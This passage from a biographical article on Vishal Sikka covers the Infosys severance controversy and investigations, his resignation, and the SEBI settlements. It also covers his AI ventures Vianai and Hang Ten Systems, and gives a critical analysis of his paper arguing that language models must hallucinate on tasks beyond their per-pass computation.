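- In June 2016 Seshasayee told the annual shareholders' meeting that Bansal knew a lot of price-sensitive information.
- Ten days later he told the founders that David Kennedy, then the company's general counsel, had taken the decision.
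- In July one director called the reasons confidential, and another said that the founders would have to sign a non-disclosure agreement to learn them.
- In October, according to Murthy, Seshasayee said that the board had felt generous.

At the press conference Sikka gave another reason, "team chemistry issues" among the managers, and praised Bansal's integrity. Some of these explanations are compatible, since a company might part with an executive who did not fit in and also pay him to protect its secrets. But they did not dispel the suspicion that Infosys had bought Bansal's silence. Seshasayee denied this, but conceded that the sum had been a subjective judgement and that the board might have decided differently in hindsight. Infosys has since written severance terms into its senior managers' contracts.

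### The complaints and the outside investigations

An anonymous complaint had already alleged that Bansal's severance was hush money. The board wrote back offering to pay for a law firm to receive any evidence, and got no reply. It then had the Indian law firm Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas investigate. The firm found no intention to silence him, and Infosys published a summary in October 2016.

Two more anonymous complaints, dated 12 and 19 February 2017, went to the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the market regulator. Infosys' *Conclusion of independent investigation into allegations made by anonymous whistleblower* (2017) lists the new allegations:

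- There were improprieties in the purchases of Panaya and Skava.
- Sikka had asked for improper deals with customers.
- The acquisitions team had acted without proper approval.
- Sikka had received inappropriate pay and run up excessive expenses.

The complaints also challenged the earlier findings about Bansal's severance. Seshasayee had told the press that the price of Panaya was within a range set by Deutsche Bank, and that Bansal himself had certified the accounts.

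The board's audit committee hired the American law firm Gibson Dunn and the consultancy Control Risks, neither of which did other work for Infosys. Their investigators interviewed more than 50 people, searched many thousands of emails and had forensic accountants examine the financial records. In a memo attached to Infosys' *Conclusion of Independent Investigation Into Allegations Made by Anonymous Whistleblower* (2017), they reported finding "no evidence whatsoever" for any of the new allegations of wrongdoing. They also judged the two earlier investigations thorough and their conclusions reasonable.

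This is strong evidence in Sikka's favour, particularly on Panaya, because the investigators had unrestricted access and risked their reputations on an unqualified conclusion. However, Infosys was paying them and published only the short memo, so outsiders could not check the reasoning. Murthy accepted that the memo cleared the managers of profiting from Panaya and the other acquisitions, but complained that it did not address how the board had approved the severance. The whistleblower had alleged, for example, that there was no audit committee or board resolution for it.

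### Resignation and Nilekani's return

The quarrel seemed to have settled down for a few months, but in July 2017 Murthy asked the board to publish the full investigation reports. Sikka resigned on 18 August. That morning, the newspaper Mint reported Murthy's claim that at least three independent directors considered Sikka better suited to be a chief technology officer than a chief executive, according to The Wire's *Vishal Sikka Resigns as Infosys CEO, Cites 'Personal Attacks' as Reason* (2017).

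Sikka complained of "false, baseless, malicious and increasingly personal attacks" and said that constant distractions kept managers from speeding up the company's transformation. He had a good case, because the company was growing, fewer staff were leaving, and two sets of investigators had found no wrongdoing, yet he had to keep answering the same accusations. He initially agreed to stay as executive vice-chairman for a salary of $1 a year, while the chief operating officer, U. B. Pravin Rao, became interim chief executive.

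The board said Murthy's "continuous assault" was the primary reason for Sikka's resignation. It accused him of demanding policy and management changes and the appointment of particular directors, and of threatening to attack the board in the media if it refused. It said it had treated his demands as suggestions and acted on those it thought good for the company. This was sound in principle, since the founders owned 12.75% of Infosys and directors have a duty to all shareholders. The board also argued that publishing the reports would discourage employees from speaking candidly in future investigations, and said that Murthy had given Gibson Dunn no evidence when the firm interviewed him.

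The Quint reported the same day that Murthy was "deeply anguished" by the statement and considered it beneath his dignity to respond to "baseless insinuations". He did reply on 29 August, saying that his questions had mainly concerned the board, whose members had deflected them towards Sikka. He pointed out that no other Infosys chief financial officer had such a generous severance clause, and that the company's own rule was to disclose when in doubt. This fairly describes his questions about Bansal, but his reported remark about Sikka's suitability was plainly about Sikka himself.

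The founders and about a dozen institutional investors, who held roughly another 10%, soon forced the board to bring back Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder and former chief executive, according to Rediff's *Murthy reveals his 3 key concerns about Infosys* (2017). Nilekani became non-executive chairman on 24 August. In Infosys' *Conference Call* with investors, he described the board's invitation as unanimous, which does not rule out heavy pressure from shareholders.

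Seshasayee, Sikka and two other directors left the board that day. According to Infosys (2017), Sikka received 90 days' base pay and a variable payment, together about $452,000, and lost all his unvested shares and options. Both sides promised in the separation agreement not to disparage each other, so the lack of public criticism between them afterwards is weak evidence of what either thought. The next day, according to Infosys' *Outcome of Board Meeting* (2017), the new board expressed regret for any distress it had caused Murthy. In December it chose another outsider, Salil Parekh of the French company Capgemini, as the permanent chief executive.

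### What the later reviews found

Nilekani reviewed the investigations himself. Murthy trusted him and had called him a stickler for good governance, so his verdict carried more weight than the old board's. On 24 October 2017 he said he was "fully persuaded" that the investigators' conclusions were correct. Domain-b's *Infosys board clears Panay probe, but keeps it under wraps* (2017) reported that the new board found no merit in the allegations about Panaya. The board considered the disclosures about Bansal's severance appropriate and timely, but thought the company could have handled the payments better. It also refused to publish the full reports, for the same reason as its predecessor.

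Murthy was disappointed and stood by every question in his speech, according to Little India's *Narayana Murthy 'Disappointed' After Nilekani Finds No Wrong in Panaya Deal*. Business Standard reported that his main question was still how and why the board had approved the severance.

SEBI's examination gave him some support on that point. According to Business Standard, SEBI's preliminary view was that the payment did not follow the company's remuneration policy, that neither the remuneration committee nor the audit committee had given the necessary approval, and that Infosys had failed to disclose the agreement in detail and on time. The last finding contradicts the new board's conclusion about disclosure. But SEBI never ruled on the matter, because Infosys applied in December 2017 to settle without admitting or denying the findings. Infosys' *Settlement order issued by the Securities and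 Exchange Board of India* (2019) reports that the company paid 3.4 million rupees, about $50,000, under an order of 15 February 2019.

In 2020 Infosys paid another 600,000 rupees, about $8,000, to settle alleged company-law offences over the same severance agreement, according to Udayavani's *Infosys pays Rs 6 lakh in fees to settle ex-CFO severance payment* (2020). Some current and former executives had applied to settle alongside the company. Neither settlement concerned the purchase of Panaya.

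## Vianai, board seats and Hang Ten Systems, 2017–2026

### The founding of Vianai

After Infosys, Sikka took a break, taught, did some consulting and began building an AI company, according to Fortune India. In March 2019 the company, then named Vian Systems, filed with the SEC to sell $50 million of its shares, Entrackr reported. It launched on 12 September as Vianai Systems, based in Palo Alto, and announced that it had "secured $50M in funding" (Vianai Systems, 2019). The $50 million may not all have been cash, because the offering included a contribution of intellectual property, whose value Entrackr does not give.

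Five days later Sikka demonstrated Vianai's platform in a keynote at Oracle's annual conference. He told Knowledge at Wharton that he hoped tens of millions of people would one day build AI systems, and that billions would use simple forms of AI in everyday life.

Several of Vianai's advisers came from earlier in Sikka's career. Henning Kagermann had been his chief executive at SAP, and the computer scientist Alan Kay had been a fellow adviser to OpenAI. The others were Indra Nooyi, formerly of PepsiCo, Sebastian Thrun of the online education company Udacity, the investor Divesh Makan and John Etchemendy, a former provost of Stanford. Etchemendy praised Vianai as "a company that gets it right at the outset", but he was not disinterested, since he advised the company and co-directed Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), which Sikka advised. HAI's other co-director, Fei-Fei Li, became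 a Vianai adviser in 2021.

In June 2021 Vianai Systems announced another $140 million in funding from SoftBank Vision Fund 2 and several individuals. According to a footnote, the fund had not yet taken in outside investors, so SoftBank was investing its own money. By then Vianai's backers included Henry Kravis and George Roberts, who co-founded the investment firm KKR, and Jerry Yang, who co-founded Yahoo. With the first $50 million, the company had raised $190 million in under three years.

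### What "human-centered AI" meant

Vianai described its products as "human-centered AI". In practice this seems to have meant that the software found patterns or made suggestions and an expert in the customer's business decided what to do. The best example is a system for Munich Re, which insures other insurers. The system searched unconventional data sources for early signs of trouble and passed them to the underwriters, who decide which risks to accept and at what price.

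Torsten Jeworrek, Munich Re's head of reinsurance, said the system had "the potential to drive significant business value", which is weaker than saying it had already done so. However, the same announcement claims successful results at "numerous world-leading enterprises".

Global Venturing lists two other products, a production planning system and a machine-learning "DevOps system for software development". The second was probably a tool for running machine-learning models, not for writing software. The investment platform MicroVentures says Vianai's tools help companies manage their models and keep them reliable and explainable. This is useful because a model can become less accurate even if its code doesn't change. For example, a demand-forecasting model trained on 2019 sales would have done badly in 2020.

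The label doesn't distinguish Vianai very clearly from its competitors, since a bank or insurer would rarely let a new model make large decisions alone. It also reflected a choice about what to sell. Sikka had wanted machines to take over much of the routine work at Infosys, but Vianai's early products were for people whose judgement the customer wanted to keep.

### Board and advisory roles

Sikka also joined the boards of three large companies while he was running Vianai.

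| Organisation | Role | Joined |
|---|---|---|
| BMW, German carmaker | Member of the supervisory board | May 2019 |
| Stanford HAI | Member of the advisory council | By September 2019 |
| Oracle, American software company | Director | December 2019 (since ended) |
| GSK, British drugmaker | Non-executive director | July 2022 |

None of these roles involves managing the organisation. At BMW he joined the supervisory board, which in the German two-board system oversees the executives, as SAP's had once overseen him. The Oracle appointment was the most surprising, because he had spent years selling HANA as a replacement for Oracle's database.

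### hila and false answers

Large language models, AI systems trained to predict text, let companies like Vianai offer software that people can question in ordinary language. But these models also hallucinate, meaning they produce false statements that read as fact. Vianai's hila is an assistant for finance, where a plausible but wrong figure can do a lot of damage.

*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) cites Vianai as an example of "augmenting or constraining LLMs with rigorous approaches". With financial data, a common way to do this is to have a database do the arithmetic instead of the language model, though hila's design may differ. If a manager asks which region's profit margin fell most last quarter, the model translates the question into a database query, the database calculates the margins, and the program displays the result with the query and the records used.

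The model then cannot output a made-up margin. It can still choose the wrong table, or interpret "last quarter" as the calendar quarter when the company's fiscal year starts in April, so somebody has to be able to read the query. In Sikka's thesis, a general reasoning program similarly handed arithmetic to a routine built for it.

### The argument of "Hallucination Stations"

Sikka wrote the paper with Varin Sikka of Stanford University. They argue that some errors are unavoidable because a language model does only a limited amount of computation.

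A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It produces one token at a time, and each time it runs the same series of calculations, however hard the question is. In the paper's test, a small model from Meta, Llama-3.2-3B, used exactly 109,243,372,873 operations on any 17-token prompt, whether it was a request to explain renewable energy or an algebra puzzle.

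The amount of computation depends on the length of the prompt. In self-attention, the model compares every token with every other, so a prompt of *N* tokens needs about *N*² comparisons. Each comparison involves *d* numbers, where *d* is the length of the list that represents a token inside the model. The paper treats *N*²·*d* as the total number of steps the model can perform. It argues that the model cannot carry out a task that needs more steps than that, and that any correct answer to such a task is an accident.

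To prove this, they use the time-hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. It shows that with sufficiently more time, a computer can solve problems it cannot solve with less. Sikka and Sikka conclude that if a prompt contains a task whose difficulty grows as *n*³ or faster, where *n*, the size of the task, is smaller than *N*, a language model or an agent built on one "will unavoidably hallucinate".

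They argue that if one agent solves a problem that exceeds the budget, a second agent verifying the solution has the same limit. Their example is the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Confirming that a route through 20 cities is the shortest by comparing it with every alternative means examining about 10¹⁷ routes. They consider this especially relevant to software because writing and verifying code is one of the main uses of language models.

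### Problems with the examples

The central idea is correct for a single pass through the model. A program that performs 109 billion operations cannot do a job that needs 200 billion. But the formula is a poor estimate of how many operations the model performs. For Llama-3.2-3B, *d* is 3,072, so *N*²·*d* for 17 tokens is less than 900,000, while the measured count is about 120,000 times larger. The formula leaves out applying the model's 3.2 billion parameters to each token, which takes about two operations per parameter and accounts for most of the computation on a short prompt.

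Even with the formula as it stands, some of the examples fail:

- **Multiplying matrices.** The usual method for two *n* × *n* tables of numbers takes *n*³ multiplications. But a prompt that writes out both tables contains at least 2*n*² tokens, which makes the budget at least 4*n*⁴·*d*. That is always more than *n*³.
- **Counting strings.** The authors treat counting the possible strings of *k* tokens as being as hard as listing them all. Listing every string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of two is hopeless, but the number of strings is just 2¹⁰⁰.
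- **Checking a route.** The Held–Karp algorithm, from 1962, finds the shortest route through 20 cities exactly in roughly 400 million steps, not 10¹⁷. The problem does become intractable for this method as the number of cities grows, but 20 is not enough to show it.

The theorem also needs a condition missing from the paper. Because *n* is smaller than *N*, *n*³ can exceed *N*²·*d* only if *n* is larger than *d*. For this model, a task that takes *n*³ steps must involve more than 3,072 items for the argument to apply. Tasks that grow exponentially exceed *N*²·*d* at much smaller values of *n*, so they support the paper's argument better than the cubic ones.

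Another problem is that Sikka and Sikka apply the word "hallucinate" to any answer to a task that exceeds the budget, even an answer that happens to be right. A model could also truthfully reply that the task is too large for it. The theorem does not explain the hallucinations that users complain about most, such as an invented court case or a wrong date, because these usually concern facts that take very little computation to look up.

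*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) cautions that the practical implications of earlier impossibility proofs need careful discussion. Those proofs use a "diagonal" argument, which constructs a case that a given system must get wrong. The paper appeared some months before "Hallucination Stations", so it is not a reply to it. But the time-hierarchy theorem also has a diagonal proof, which likewise shows that hard cases exist without showing how often they occur in practice.

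### Long reasoning, tools and the results of 2026

Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Each token they write adds another pass through the model, so at Llama's rate of 6.4 billion operations per token, 10,000 tokens of reasoning add at least 64 trillion operations. The total computation therefore depends on the length of the reasoning as well as the length of the prompt.

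Sikka and Sikka doubt that this helps, for two reasons. One is that each step still has the same limit. This argument is unconvincing, since a processor also does a limited amount of work in each cycle but can run very long calculations over many cycles.

Their other reason, that models cannot write enough tokens for many complex tasks, is much better. They cite Apple researchers who found that reasoning models failed on harder versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. Ten disks take 1,023 moves and 20 disks take 1,048,575. At ten tokens a move, the 20-disk puzzle needs over ten million tokens, while the longest prompts the paper mentions are around a million. Errors also accumulate, so a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time and never notices a mistake has a 36% chance of completing the ten-disk puzzle.

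Tools remove much of this difficulty. A model can write a program of about a dozen lines that prints all the moves for 20 disks, and a second short program can replay them to check that each is legal. Both programs are the same length for 20 disks as for three. The paper acknowledges that composite systems, and several models working together, can do more than a single model. This is hard to reconcile with its claim about agents, because an agent normally calls its model many times and often runs code.

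Checking is also easier than they suggest in many important cases. They write that verifying a task is often harder than doing it, which may be true of proving that a route is the shortest, but a mathematical proof is usually easier to check than to find. Finding one may take years, while a proof checker such as Lean only has to confirm that each step follows. By late 2026, AI systems had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, and Lean had checked some of the proofs. Agents were also often finishing programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

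These results are consistent with the claim about a single pass, but they show that it has little bearing on what a model can achieve with time to reason, a computer to run code on and a reliable way to test the result. The paper's advice to take "extreme care" where accuracy matters is still reasonable, but its conclusion that agents cannot in general check each other's work was too strong.

### Statements on AI in 2026

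In 2026, Sikka spoke enthusiastically in public about using AI to build software but was sceptical of larger claims about the technology. In a keynote at India's AI summit, he cited a software project that took 14 days. In February, he called artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work, "nonsense".

He used the same word in September about warnings that AI could end humanity, according to Business Today's *'AI ending humanity is nonsense'* (2026). He noted that people at the leading AI laboratories were making these statements and added, "Who knows what the reasoning for that is". Their motives are fair to question, since laboratories may gain from making their products sound powerful. But motives don't settle whether the warnings are right, and some of the people giving them have no laboratory to promote.

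His 2025 paper offers little support for either position. People can also do only a limited amount of thinking per second, and they overcome this with time, paper, computers and colleagues. A limit on each step therefore does not rule out general intelligence or show that a system could not be dangerous.

### Hang Ten Systems

Sikka founded Hang Ten Systems in May 2026. On 24 June the company announced $32 million in seed funding, led by Mayfield, with a strategic investment from Aramco Ventures, the venture capital arm of Saudi Aramco. Angel investors also took part.

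Hang Ten sells services to large companies, so it is closer to Infosys than to Vianai. It argues that companies have traditionally adapted standard enterprise software because writing their own programs cost too much. It says AI has made writing software cheap enough for Hang Ten to build programs to fit the customer and keep changing them afterwards.

It does this with agentic code generation, in which AI models plan, write, run and correct code over many steps. The company adds a library of reusable "skills", presumably instructions and code for tasks that recur across customers, and a "bench" of forward-deployed engineers, who work closely with the customer. *Rebuilding Enterprise Software for the Agentic Era* (Chaddha, 2026) lists the company's specialities as finance, personnel systems, software development and SAP migrations. The last of these suits Sikka well, as he spent 12 years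 at SAP.

A company with custom software has to pay for all of its security fixes and legal updates, while the maker of a standard package spreads those costs over thousands of customers. Neither announcement discusses this disadvantage. Hang Ten's offer to run the software as well as build it may be an answer, but the customer would then depend on a very young supplier.

The first customers Hang Ten named were Fresenius, a German healthcare group, and Siemens Gamesa, a maker of wind turbines. Channel Dive and Chaddha name Siemens Energy, which owns Siemens Gamesa, so they probably mean the same work. Vinod Philip, Siemens Gamesa's chief executive, said Hang Ten was helping with "several strategic initiatives". He gave no results, though it was early to expect any.

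Chaddha is Mayfield's managing partner and has known Sikka for 25 years. His praise comes from an investor, and his statement that Sikka "architected SAP HANA" gives Sikka more credit than the database's history supports.

It is unclear whether Sikka still runs Vianai. Stanford HAI described him as Vianai's chief executive in March 2026, and MicroVentures did so in June, but organisations are often slow to update such pages. Hang Ten's announcement mentions his time at SAP and Infosys but not Vianai. Two of Vianai's senior executives, Navin Budhiraja and Sanjay Rajagopalan, are now among Hang Ten's leaders. Sikka has probably moved most of his attention to Hang Ten, whatever his formal title at Vianai.

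Hang Ten claims that two to four people can do work that once took about 30, a reduction of roughly 90%. To assess this, a customer would need to know whether both teams delivered the same thing, whether the count includes the customer's own staff, and how much repair the software needed later. If the figure is even roughly right, Hang Ten has an advantage over established IT services companies such as Infosys, which would lose revenue by cutting a team of 30 to three under an hourly contract. As a new company, Hang Ten has no such revenue to protect.

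The announcement mentions expert engineers but does not specify who approves a program before a customer relies on it. Sikka's paper implies that a second language model should not be the final check. Automated tests can catch many faults, but somebody who knows the business still has to decide whether the tests cover the right things. On a team of two to four, that person may be responsible for a lot of code.
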